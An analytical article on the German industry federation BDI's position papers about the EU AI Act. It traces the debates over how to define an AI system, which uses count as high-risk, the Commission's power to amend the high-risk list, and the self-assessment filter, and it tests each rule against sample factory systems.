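# The Federation of German Industries' position papers on the European Commission's 2021 AI Act proposal

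## What the Commission proposed and what BDI published in reply

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the first general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The Federation of German Industries (Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie, BDI) published detailed comments on the draft on 8 November 2021 and returned to the subject in several later papers. BDI wanted such a law, but over the years it objected to how much software the law would count as AI, how many uses would fall into a strictly regulated "high-risk" class that the Commission could enlarge, and how much the duties would burden industrial companies and small firms. The EU adopted the law, now called the AI Act, in 2024 after many changes, and amended it in 2026.

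### BDI and its members

According to BDI's *Members* page, only trade associations that represent an entire industrial or service sector in Germany can join BDI. It had 40 member associations in May 2022, according to its *EU-Data-Act-Proposal* (2022), and has 38 now. They represent more than 100,000 companies with about eight million employees. BDI cites these figures when it speaks for "German industry", though the companies belong to it only through their associations.

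BDI's committees and working groups supply the expertise for its positions, according to its *About us* page. BDI's *Our mission Statement* (2023) says the federation bases those positions on the principles of the social market economy and its members' interests, and measures its success by how far the positions become political reality. So its papers on AI are advocacy by people who know how factories work and have a stake in the result. The Bundestag lobby register's entry *Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie e.V.* (2024) puts BDI's 2022 spending on lobbying, across all subjects, at about 8.4 million euros, with 111 to 120 staff.

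The papers of individual sectors show more clearly why a law on AI matters to manufacturers. VDMA, the machine builders' association, pointed out that AI in the safety parts of a machine would count as high-risk even where the EU's Machinery Directive already covered the machine. AI that evaluates staff would also count as high-risk, and VDMA expected extra work for its members. The draft also covered systems outside the EU if someone used their output inside it. ZVEI (2021), the electrical industry's association, replied that a provider usually does not know where a customer will use the output. VDA, the car makers' association, warned in *KI-Verordnung („Artificial Intelligence Act“)* (2023) that requiring a human to watch a high-risk system continuously could delay automated driving.

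### How the 2021 proposal worked

The Commission set out its options in a White Paper in February 2020. It then proposed a "horizontal" law, with one set of rules for every sector instead of separate rules for medicine, transport and so on (*Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2021, German version). The rules applied to "AI systems", defined as software developed with any technique on an annexed list. Bitkom (2022), the digital industry's association, criticised this definition as too broad.

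The Commission proposed rules that varied in strictness across four levels of risk. It wanted to ban a few practices outright, such as manipulating people through subliminal techniques. Companies could market high-risk AI systems, which pose significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, only if the systems met detailed requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, risk management and human oversight. A third group, including chatbots and "deepfakes" (synthetic images, sound or video that pass for real), faced only transparency requirements. msg's *Artificial Intelligence*, a software company's overview of the draft, explains that voluntary codes of conduct would cover everything else.

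Nearly all the obligations applied to high-risk systems, so the rules for classifying a system as high-risk mattered most to manufacturers. Under existing product-safety law, an AI system was high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex II, and if that law required an outside body to check the product. BVMed, the medical technology association, gave the example that any AI medical device needing such a check would automatically count as high-risk. A system was also high-risk if its use was listed in Annex III, which included the evaluation of staff, regardless of the product involved. The law could therefore apply to a manufacturer through both the machines it sold and the software its personnel department used.

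The proposal would have let the Commission add uses to Annex III by delegated act, a rule that changes non-essential parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within a deadline.

The Commission tried to avoid duplicate checks on the product route. Machines, toys and medical devices already go through a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks that a product meets the legal requirements before it reaches the market. The new AI requirements would become part of that assessment. The AI law would cover safety risks from the AI system, and the product law would cover the safety of the finished machine. The draft would not apply directly to vehicles and aircraft, which fall under an older type of EU safety law. Instead, the Commission would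 have to take the AI requirements into account when it next wrote detailed rules under those laws, so VDA's fear for automated driving was about rules that did not yet exist.

The 2021 proposal placed most duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A machine builder that buys image-recognition software and sells it under its own brand is a provider, even if it wrote none of the code. Those who only use a system professionally, called "users" in the proposal and "deployers" in the adopted Act, had fewer duties. In *Germany and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a July 2022 article, the lawyer Axel Spies noted that fines could reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, more than under EU data protection law.

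BDI was still unhappy with the line between these roles two years later. *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), which BDI wrote with the Confederation of German Employers' Associations (BDA), asked for much clearer criteria for when a user who alters a system, or markets it under a new name, takes on other duties. This was a reasonable request, because industrial customers often adapt what they buy. BDI's second complaint was weaker. Parliament had renamed the user the "deployer", but BDI's *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023) treated the deployer as a new role between manufacturer and user, and warned against giving it disproportionate obligations. The concern about obligations had some basis, because Parliament did want to give this party more duties, including an assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

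Some annex numbers in these papers differ from those in the current law. In the 2021 proposal, Annex I listed the software techniques that count as AI, and Annex II listed the product-safety laws. The adopted Act dropped the list of techniques and moved the product-safety laws to Annex I, so "Annex II" in a BDI paper of 2023 refers to what is now Annex I. Annex III lists the high-risk uses in both versions.

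### The legislative procedure and BDI's papers

The Commission proposed the AI Act as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the Council each prepare their own version of a Commission proposal, negotiate a common text with the Commission in meetings known as the trilogue, and then both vote on the result. Each stage gives interest groups a new text to comment on, and BDI's papers follow these stages fairly closely.

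The Commission's public consultation on its proposal closed on 6 August 2021. The umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce submitted a statement dated 5 August, which DIHK (2023) mentions. No BDI submission has been found, so it is unclear whether BDI made one.

BDI's first known response is *EU rules for artificial intelligence*, a short article for general readers on its website. It has no date, but the wording places it in 2021, after April. BDI argued that the Commission had defined high-risk applications too broadly, so that less risky industrial applications would face the full requirements, and that this would deter small firms and start-ups. It named no application that the draft would wrongly have classed as high-risk. Its examples (spotting production errors, sorting customers' e-mails, chatbots for standard questions) illustrate how simple AI can be, and as described they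 would mostly have fallen outside the high-risk rules. BDI also did not object in the article to the definition of an AI system.

BDI's detailed comments, *Proposal for a Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), followed on 8 November 2021. In its summary, the federation saw "considerable need for improvement in many areas" of the Commission's draft. The Council was already working on its own version by then. Italy's remarks on the first 29 articles had been circulated five days earlier in the Council of the EU's working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021).

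Parliament's committees for the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE), which shared the lead on the proposal, released a joint draft report on 20 April 2022, according to AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group. BDI replied on 8 July with its next paper, *Comments on the IMCO-LIBE Draft Report on the European AI Act* (2022). The federation welcomed "numerous amendments that aim in a right direction" but still asked for significant changes. By that summer, Spies reported, about 3,000 amendments awaited reconciliation.

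Searches found only BDI's brief summaries of the November 2021 and July 2022 comments. The 2021 article and the two 2023 papers are available in full, so the article is the best evidence of what BDI wanted in 2021.

A joint paper of the German business community from this period is easy to mistake for BDI's own. The Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft announced it on 11 May 2022 in *Position Paper on the EU Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which says the paper calls for a narrower definition of AI and for risk classes that reflect a system's actual use. The joint paper itself, which the Bankenverband hosts as *Position Paper on the EU Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, has no list of signatories, though BDI may well have signed it. Without confirmation, its demands are evidence of what German business wanted in 2022 but can't be attributed to BDI.

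According to *Europäische KI-Verordnung*, a CDU/CSU motion in the German parliament, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. BDI then published two papers for the trilogue. The first, issued with BDA in July 2023, lists nine core demands over six pages, in German. It goes well beyond the Commission's draft, covering liability for damage and AI at the workplace, and wrongly dates the proposal to April 2022. The second, dated 19 September 2023, is more technical. In it, BDI went through the draft article by article, compared the three institutions' versions and said which one it preferred, if any.

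In September 2023, BDI assumed that only points already raised by one of the institutions still had a chance, and it left out other changes that it "would have appreciated". Where it preferred the Council's wording, it was choosing among three existing texts, and that choice may differ considerably from what it had asked for in 2021. By 2023, the subject had also changed. Both papers from that year deal at length with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, while BDI observed that the Commission's draft had touched on generative AI only indirectly.

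The Council gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, as KI Bundesverband's *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union* (2024) reported that day. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the law firm CMS's *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*. BDI continued to lobby on the Act, most recently with *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a paper on that year's amendment.

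### What BDI supported

In the 2021 article, BDI welcomed the Commission's "technology-open and risk-based approach" and held that rules shaped by European values could give European companies a competitive advantage. "Technology-open" means that the law should not favour or penalise particular technical methods. In a statement that Spies quoted in 2022, Iris Plöger, a member of BDI's executive board, supported a focus on "AI systems that may be associated with particularly high risks". She warned that overregulation would discourage innovative applications at the outset, while Europe was competing with China, the United States and Israel.

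BDI's main complaint depends on the principle that riskier uses should face stricter rules. By that principle, which the Commission itself adopted, putting a harmless industrial application in the high-risk class is a mistake, and BDI could say so without opposing the law. Spies expressed the same concern by saying that some groups in Parliament wanted so many high-risk uses that the pyramid of risk levels would come to look like a pumpkin. BDI was still insisting on a pyramid of risk levels in September 2023.

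BDI also supported regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision before marketing them. The Commission had proposed these along with other help for small firms and start-ups. In 2021 BDI called the measures "fundamentally positive" but wanted them expanded, without specifying how. Two years later, BDI and BDA asked that sandboxes involve little paperwork so that small firms could take part, and welcomed faster testing procedures for participants. They added that sandboxes could not make up for rules elsewhere in the law that hinder innovation.

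By then BDI also sided with the Commission's draft against some of Parliament's amendments. On data governance, record-keeping and the labelling of AI-generated content, BDI preferred the Commission's or the Council's wording to Parliament's. For instance, Parliament wanted high-risk systems to record their energy consumption, but BDI considered this a matter for environmental law. BDI also defended a clause in the 2021 draft that let providers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, where they needed it to detect and correct bias.

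## The definition of an AI system

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, so their definition determines how much software a company must check against the rest of the law. Under Article 3(1) of the 2021 proposal, software was an AI system if its developers had used at least one of the techniques in Annex I and it could, for objectives set by people, generate outputs such as "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing the environments they interact ...". Nearly all useful software produces some output of this kind, so the list of techniques had to distinguish AI from other software, and it did so poorly.

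### Annex I and the Commission's reasons

Annex I (2021) listed three groups of techniques, which Nörtemann (2022) summarised for the insurance industry in *The Artificial Intelligence Act*. The first was machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from example data instead of a programmer's instructions. The second was logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems that draw conclusions from a store of facts and rules. The third was statistical approaches, search and optimisation, which caused much of the trouble because ordinary programs use them. For example, a spreadsheet that draws a trend line through last year's sales uses a statistical method and produces a prediction.

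Article 4 would have let the Commission update the list by delegated act, as long as new techniques resembled those already on it. The Commission could have widened the reach of the law this way without amending Article 3. In March 2022 an amendment in Parliament's industry committee, recorded by the tracking site Parltrack, would have kept such updates "within the scope of the definition". That safeguard was circular under the Commission's wording, because the definition depended on the list.

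In the explanatory memorandum to its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the European Commission said it wanted a definition "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". It added the list of techniques for legal certainty, so that companies could look up their own. It considered the law as a whole proportionate because the heavy duties were reserved for high-risk systems. On that view, a broad definition places little burden on most companies, since a trend line in a spreadsheet may count as AI but would carry few duties.

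The Commission knew that many stakeholders wanted a different definition. Its consultation on the 2020 White Paper drew 1,215 contributions, 352 of them from companies and business associations. The Commission reported that stakeholders mostly requested "a narrow, clear and precise definition for AI".

### Who objected

Other groups had criticised the definition before BDI did. On 6 August 2021, seven national AI associations called it too broad in the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). In September, DOT Europe (2021), which represents online and technology companies, asked the legislators to exclude purely statistical and linear programming systems. The same month, the law firm Clifford Chance warned in *The new EU regulation on artificial intelligence* (2021) that the definition could capture almost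 any business software.

BusinessEurope, the European business federation to which BDI belongs, took the same position in October. *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021) recommended the definition by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 experts that had advised the Commission since 2018. That definition centres on intelligent behaviour and some degree of autonomy. BDI published its detailed comments twelve days later and may well have agreed, but its membership in BusinessEurope does not prove that it did. The earliest known BDI demand for a narrower definition of AI dates from July 2023.

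Legal scholars raised the same objection as business. In *The European Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, Ebers, Hoch and colleagues (2021) concluded that Article 3(1) and Annex I together covered "almost every computer program". But they saw a case for a broad definition for the banned practices, because people whom software manipulates or scores are no better off if a programmer wrote its rules by hand.

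Ebers and colleagues, though, thought the definition was too broad for high-risk systems. The Commission had justified the requirements by citing opacity, complexity, dependence on data and autonomous behaviour. Machine learning often has these traits, while simple rule-based programs have few or none. This is a better argument than the general complaint that the law covers too much software, because it compares the definition with the Commission's own reasons for regulating.

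Governments had similar doubts. In comments that the Council of the EU circulated on 3 November 2021, Denmark objected that the definition covered common statistical systems that had existed for decades. It wanted Article 3(1) to require "a level of autonomy", and a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) to exclude software that merely executes codified rules. It was also sceptical of defining AI in an annex that the Commission could update. Denmark was one of 17 governments whose comments on these articles and annexes appear in a Council table.

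The joint German business paper of May 2022 proposed defining AI by technique. Its definition would have excluded algorithms without "any form of machine learning or self-optimisation", along with linear models and established statistical methods. A trained neural network would still have counted as AI, even if it did not change after training. BDI and BDA proposed a much narrower definition a year later.

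### BDI's wording in 2023

By then the legislators had rewritten the definition. In late 2021 the Council presidency proposed that an AI system must "infer" how to reach its objectives through learning, reasoning or modelling. Bitkom discussed that draft in January 2022 and considered adding wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 2019 definition many governments already used. The Council's position of December 2022 kept inference and required "elements of autonomy". It deleted Annex I and mentioned only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, so using statistics or optimisation alone no longer made a system AI. The Commission's power would have shrunk to specifying the technical elements of those two approaches.

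In June 2023, Parliament instead followed the OECD and defined an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and generates outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. Its article named no technique and did not require inference.

In their July response, BDI and BDA proposed the narrowest definition of AI in any known BDI paper. They wanted it to cover only systems that continue to learn by themselves, and to exclude systems that industry had used for years, for example in robotics. They did not explain how to treat an established type of robot with a new, trained camera system.

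In September BDI used softer wording. *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* called for a narrow definition of an AI system as a machine-based system "with learning capability" designed for use "with elements of autonomy". The federation preferred the Council's "elements" to Parliament's "levels", presumably because a level of autonomy can be zero. It also wanted a reference to machine learning and a clearer explanation of autonomy.

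BDI's main criticism in that paper, a reasonable one, was that under Parliament's article "any computer program that produces any output is covered", and that only Recital 6 kept ordinary software out. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding on their own. BDI therefore asked the legislators to move the limits into Article 3(1). A company that builds machines for twenty years of use has good reason to want those limits in the binding text. BDI also wanted "modelling capabilities" deleted from the recital, since many conventional programs model something.

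### The adopted definition

In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition, and the EU legislators adopted nearly the same wording. Under Article 3(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is a machine-based system designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. It infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The legislators dropped the list of techniques and the Commission's power to amend it. Article 4, which contained that power in the proposal, now deals with AI literacy.

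BDI got part of what it wanted. The article includes the requirement to infer and closely fits the OECD definition, a fit that BDI had called paramount for companies that operate internationally. But "levels" of autonomy stayed, and the exclusion of systems that only execute rules written by people is still in a recital (now Recital 12), along with the word "modelling". That exclusion is close to what Denmark had requested in 2021. Because so many governments and associations pushed in the same direction, nobody can say how much of the change BDI caused.

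In January 2024 the German AI association, KI Bundesverband (2024), was still critical of the definition, but it asked whether the failure of the whole Act might do more damage.

The Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025. It explained that the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a system that never changes after its release can be an AI system. It also listed software that normally falls outside the definition, including basic data processing and simple forecasts based on an average. It excluded systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, and gave linear and logistic regression as examples. In its view, such methods can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the exclusion of regression is open to dispute because people use it for far more than optimisation.

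BDI returned to the definition in its comments of 23 February 2026 on the Digital Omnibus on AI. BDI (2026) asked the legislators to make adaptivity, which it described as the capacity to "adjust parameters or behaviour in response to environmental changes or new input data", an essential characteristic of AI systems in Article 3. It wanted to distinguish AI from static software components that product legislation already governs.

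### Three factory systems under each test

Three systems that one factory might use show how far these definitions differ. The first is a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that follows an engineer's rule to close a valve when the pressure passes a limit. The second is a program that predicts when a bearing will fail. It uses linear regression, which calculates from past failures how much weight to give to vibration and temperature, then adds up the weighted readings. The third is a neural network that inspects photographs of finished parts for scratches. Engineers trained it on labelled pictures and then fixed its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. bidt's *machine learning*, a glossary entry by a Bavarian research institute, lists predicting machine failures and recognising defects on workpieces as typical machine-learning tasks.

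| Test | Controller with written rules | Regression, calculated once | Neural network, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | Arguable | AI system | AI system |
| July 2023: goes on learning by itself | Not AI | Not AI | Not AI |
| September 2023: learning capability, elements of autonomy | Not AI | Unclear | Unclear |
| February 2026: adaptivity | Depends on the reading | Depends on the reading | Depends on the reading |
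| Adopted Article 3(1), with the 2025 guidelines | Not AI | Probably not AI | AI system |

Under the 2021 proposal, the controller was a borderline case. A fixed rule about pressure is hardly an "expert system", but Ebers and colleagues read the logic-based group as covering programs that simply execute pre-programmed rules. The regression fit the definition more clearly, because it is both a statistical method and a basic form of machine learning.

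The September 2023 results depend on what "learning capability" means. If a system only needs to have learned during development, the neural network passes, and the regression probably does too. If the system must be able to learn in use, both fail, as they do under the July test.

The 2026 wording has a similar problem. If it means that a system must adjust its parameters in use, none of the three is AI. But "behaviour in response to … new input data" could describe all of them. The controller, for example, closes the valve when a new pressure reading arrives. BDI wanted to keep static software out, so it surely did not mean to include the controller. The proposed clarification would therefore need further clarification.

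The main weakness of the July 2023 test is that it can cover a simple model and exclude one that nobody can interpret. If the regression program recalculated its weights every night from the day's readings, without anyone's help, it would count as an AI system because it kept learning by itself. An engineer could still read the whole model on one line. The neural network would remain outside the law, though it may have millions of parameters that nobody can interpret. The adopted definition, read with the guidelines, comes much closer to the traits that worried the Commission.

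Even as an AI system, the neural network would usually not be high-risk, like BDI's own 2021 example of spotting production errors.

### Should an AI system have to keep learning?

There is a reasonable case for treating continual learning as special. An inspector can test a machine once and rely on the result if its software never changes, but the result may no longer hold if the software later alters itself. Manufacturers also have long experience with static software under product-safety law, and a second set of rules for it may add little.

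But this is an argument for extra checks on systems that change, and the 2021 proposal already included such a check. The European Commission explained that a substantial modification would require a new conformity assessment, while changes that the provider had planned and documented in advance would not. This rule deals with the problem without exempting every system that stays the same.

The exemption would be very large, because providers usually fix a model's parameters before release and change them only through updates. For example, if software that ranks job applicants has learned from past hiring decisions to favour men, it will go on favouring men for as long as the company uses it, because it does not learn anything new. BDI's point about existing product law does not apply to recruitment software, which is not part of a machine and does not go through a machine's safety checks.

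The test would also be easy to avoid. A provider could switch off automatic learning, retrain the model in-house every month and send customers the new version. Customers would get almost the same product, but the system would no longer "learn by itself".

A provider may also be able to evade a list of techniques by relabelling its method or using one that isn't listed yet. This risk was the argument for the Article 4 power, and it is also a reason to prefer the adopted approach, which depends on whether a system infers. The 2021 list was still largely up to date in 2023. Its machine learning entry was broad enough to include the models behind the new chatbots, and critics had attacked the list for including too much.

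BDI's demand that the definition require learning also conflicts with its own principle of being "technology-open", a quality it praised in the Commission's approach in 2021. Such a definition would cover a program that learned to reject loan applicants but not one that rejects the same people by written rules. The adopted Act has this problem to some extent, since Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules written solely by people.

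Requiring an AI system to learn would also conflict with the OECD's definition, which BDI wanted the EU's to be compatible with. The OECD's 2019 definition did not mention learning, and since 2023 the OECD has treated adaptiveness as something that varies between AI systems. If the EU made adaptiveness essential, companies that sell worldwide would again face two definitions.

In February 2026, BDI listed adaptivity among the points that the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal had left out. It is unconfirmed whether Parliament and the Council addressed it in the amendment that entered into force that July.

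## The high-risk list and the Commission's power to change it

Under Article 6 of the 2021 proposal, an AI system could become high-risk through product-safety law or through the list of uses in Annex III. By 2023, BDI was asking for changes to both routes.

### Safety components and listed uses

Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system was high-risk only if it was a regulated product or a safety component of one, and product law required a third-party check. The proposal defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The adopted Act kept this wording, so a system can be a safety component even if its provider did not intend it to be one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes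 a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the software is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only plans heating times around a family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave a room cold or raise the heating bill.

Annex III, to which Article 6(2) referred, listed specific uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The employment uses, for example, were recruitment, decisions on promotion and dismissal, task allocation, and staff monitoring. A translation program was not high-risk merely because a personnel department used it.

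Under Article 6, a system was automatically high-risk if its provider intended it for a listed use, regardless of how much it influenced a decision. A program that sorted job applications into folders could be in the same class as one that rejected candidates.

### BDI's demand that context should decide

Most of the examples of industrial AI that BDI gave in 2021 fell outside the high-risk class, because manufacturing is not one of the eight listed areas and ordinary production software is rarely a safety component.

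The Japanese business federation Keidanren gave a better example for BDI's complaint in *欧州AI規制法案に対する意見*, its comments on the proposal. It pointed to diagnostic AI that helps technicians maintain safety components. This is a real industrial use that the 2021 text could have classed as high-risk. Keidanren argued that the law should not do so because nobody has to follow the system's advice and a person makes the decision. But a technician who trusts the system may never look at a worn brake that it has reported as sound.

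In November 2021, the German Bar Association complained that a simple split between high-risk and everything else left less room for other levels of risk (Pingen, 2022, *DAV Position Paper on Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*). In its known demands from 2023, BDI tried to solve the same problem by asking for more systems to be excluded from the high-risk class.

In July 2023, BDI and BDA called a blanket approach to Annex III inappropriate. They wanted a listed application to be classified as high-risk based on its specific context and type of use, and they wanted the same for AI in products under Annex II (2021). They also asked for an unbureaucratic way to correct wrong classifications, with the criteria set in the law itself rather than by national authorities.

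In September, BDI made a more precise proposal for products. *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* proposes that AI in a product that needs outside certification should be high-risk only if it directly influences the safety-relevant elements that make certification necessary. Suppose a metal press needs an outside check because workers load it by hand, and an AI system monitors its hydraulic pressure. The system would be high-risk under the Commission's text if its failure could injure someone, but it might not be under BDI's proposal, because the pressure is not the reason for the check.

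The proposal follows product law in one respect, since the class would depend on the hazard that worried the legislators. But it would have been hard to apply, because machinery law lists whole types of machine that need special checks without saying which component makes each one dangerous. The legislators' concern about hands caught in a press also makes no difference to a worker injured by a burst pipe.

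For Annex III, BDI preferred the Council's version, which exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted to exempt systems that posed no significant risk, but BDI thought "significant risk" was too vague to apply in manufacturing without guidelines. It also objected that Parliament would make providers notify a regulator and wait for confirmation. Two months earlier, BDI and BDA had praised Parliament for letting companies contest a high-risk classification, apparently through the same procedure.

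### Adding to the list without a new law

Article 7 of the 2021 proposal let the Commission add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III by delegated act. Each new use had to fall within one of the list's eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights had to be at least as severe and as probable as that of uses already listed.

The Commission had to consider eight criteria when it made this comparison:

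- the system's intended purpose
- how widely people used it or were likely to use it
- whether it had already caused harm or serious concern, according to reports to the authorities
- how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect
- whether those people depended on the outcome and could not reasonably opt out
- whether they were in a weak position relative to the user, for instance because of age or an imbalance of power
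- how easily someone could reverse the outcome
- whether existing EU law already offered redress or prevented the risk

Parliament and the Council would have had three months to object to a delegated act, and either could extend that period by three months. Either could also revoke the Commission's power altogether. But they could only reject an act as a whole, not amend it. EU rules make rejection hard, because Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those absent, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments.

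In its explanatory memorandum, the European Commission said the law should intervene only where concern was justified or foreseeable in the near future. It wanted mechanisms for adapting the law as technology developed and new concerns arose. The AI Act took more than three years to pass. Assuming housing counts as an essential service, if landlords had started to rank tenants with AI in 2025 and the rankings had shut out certain groups, the Commission could have dealt with it by delegated act much sooner than a new law could have been passed.

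Companies had reason to worry about planning, because a provider could spend years on a product and then find that a delegated act had made it high-risk, and Article 7 did not guarantee a transition period. For manufacturers, however, the eight areas limited this danger considerably. The Commission could have added another kind of personnel software but not quality control in factories, which no area covered. Article 7 also did not allow it to change the list of product-safety laws.

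The more serious defect was that the Commission could add entries to Annex III but not remove them. It had to review the list every year, but removing an entry it found unnecessary would have taken a full legislative procedure.

BDI's 2021 article does not mention Article 7, and none of the later BDI papers available in full contains a request to abolish the Commission's power to change the list. In July 2023, BDI and BDA wrote that the AI Act would always have to remain a "dynamic" law. They wanted business to have a permanent, institutional role when the authorities reassess risk classes. They also wanted sectoral guidelines and implementing rules that could change "without lengthy legislative procedures" (in the German text). So by 2023 BDI was more concerned with having a say in changes than with preventing them. A formal role for business would bring useful knowledge into the process,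 but the companies whose products are under review would have an obvious interest in the result.

The adopted Article 7 corrects the main defect by letting the Commission remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. The Council had proposed this in 2022. The Commission can also modify existing entries. The list of criteria has grown to eleven and includes the benefits of a system and whether a person can override it. The power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

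### The filter

Under Article 6(3) of the adopted Act, a system with a use on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions. The provider must intend it to:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
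- perform a preparatory task for an assessment

A system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance or reliability, is always high-risk. Providers decide for themselves whether the filter applies. They must document their reasons before marketing the system and, under Article 49(2), register it in an EU database.

More than a hundred civil society organisations opposed the idea in September 2023, while the legislators were still negotiating. They objected that companies could decide for themselves whether the duties applied to them, and asked for a return to the Commission's automatic rule. The objection is strong, because a provider saves money by exempting itself, and a rejected job applicant cannot check whether the software did only preparatory work.

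The adopted filter is tighter than the drafts these groups attacked. It has a closed set of conditions and the exception for profiling, and the authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But they usually act after the system is on the market, and outsiders mainly rely on the database to find out who has used the filter. In its Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, and BDI welcomed the proposal in February 2026. The duty seems to have survived, since the compliance firm Secure Privacy (2026) still listed a public database among the burdens of using the filter on 28 July, just after the amendment entered into force.

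BDI got an exemption for minor systems, which providers can use without waiting for a regulator's approval, but it did not get a general test of context. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that risk is not assessed beyond the exemption's four conditions, which it wants providers to interpret narrowly. A harmless system that meets none of them therefore remains high-risk. Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system either, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

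### Three systems under both texts

A factory might use AI to find scratches on finished parts, sort job applications, and stop a robot in an emergency. Whether the job application tool counts as high-risk depends on what it does with the applications.

| System | 2021 proposal | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for scratches on parts | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Tool that files applications by vacancy | High-risk on a plain reading | Exempt through the filter if it does no profiling |
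| Tool that ranks applicants | High-risk | High-risk |
| Camera system that stops a robot when a person comes near | High-risk if product law requires an outside check | High-risk on the same condition, which the draft guidelines read broadly |

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety function, so the scratch detector is not a safety component. The answer is less clear if the detector checks brake discs, where a missed crack could kill someone. But it would still be part of the production line rather than the car, which suggests that it is not a safety component of the car.

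Maintenance software raises a similar difficulty. In its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the implementation of the AI Act’s rules* (2025), a reply to a Commission questionnaire, the German Bar Association asked whether AI that predicts when a hydraulic press needs maintenance is a safety component, or whether the AI would have to control something like the emergency stop. The European Commission has since taken the wider view in a draft that treats detecting worn parts as a safety function if neglecting them could injure people. Keidanren's diagnostic AI and much of the predictive maintenance in German factories could therefore be high-risk if the product also needs an outside check. BDI would have had a stronger case in 2021 if it had used this example.

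The filter could exempt some tools that handle job applications. The Commission accepts that a system which sorts university applications by level of study performs a narrow procedural task, and a tool that files job applications by vacancy is hard to distinguish from it. A tool that scores or ranks candidates does not meet this condition. A tool that predicts each candidate's performance is also profiling them, so no other condition can exempt it.

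An ordinary emergency-stop button wired to a switch is not AI. The Commission's examples of safety components include a camera system that stops a robot when it recognises a person in the robot's work area. Whether that system is high-risk depends on whether an outside check is required. Some product laws let manufacturers assess a product themselves if it follows harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance. In the Commission's view, such a product still counts as one that must undergo an outside check.

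This is a generous reading of Article 6(1), which covers a product that "is required to undergo" such an assessment. The Commission supports it with a recital in the new toy safety law, under which the manufacturer's choice of procedure should not affect the classification. That makes sense as policy, since the hazard is the same whoever checks the machine. But machine builders can fairly argue that the text is narrower, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

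### How many systems are high-risk?

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that 5 to 15 percent of all AI applications would be high-risk. Two studies by appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes AI use in companies, produced higher figures. In one of them, the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), 33 percent of the 113 European AI start-ups surveyed expected their own systems to be high-risk.

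In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems for use in companies. It classified 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as not high-risk, and could not decide on the remaining 40 percent. If all the unclear systems were high-risk, the high-risk share would reach 58 percent. The unclear cases mostly concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

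These figures give BDI some support, but little for its claim that the class was too broad. The start-ups were guessing about their own products, neither sample represents all AI systems in Europe, and both studies came before the final filter. More fundamentally, a high share does not prove that the law is wrong, because companies that sell recruitment or medical software ought to have many high-risk systems. Showing that the class was too broad would require counting the systems in it that pose little risk.

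The 40 percent figure matters more. If specialists with time to study the draft could not classify that share of systems, a small machine builder would have struggled too. BDI and BDA warned in July 2023 that uncertainty about risk classes could keep companies out of the market.

### The 2026 guidelines and BDI's latest requests

The adopted Act required the Commission to publish classification guidelines with practical examples by February 2026. The Commission released a draft on 19 May, and it was still a draft in September. VDA's *Stellungnahme zur Klassifizierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen* (2026) welcomed the draft as an important aid to interpreting the Act.

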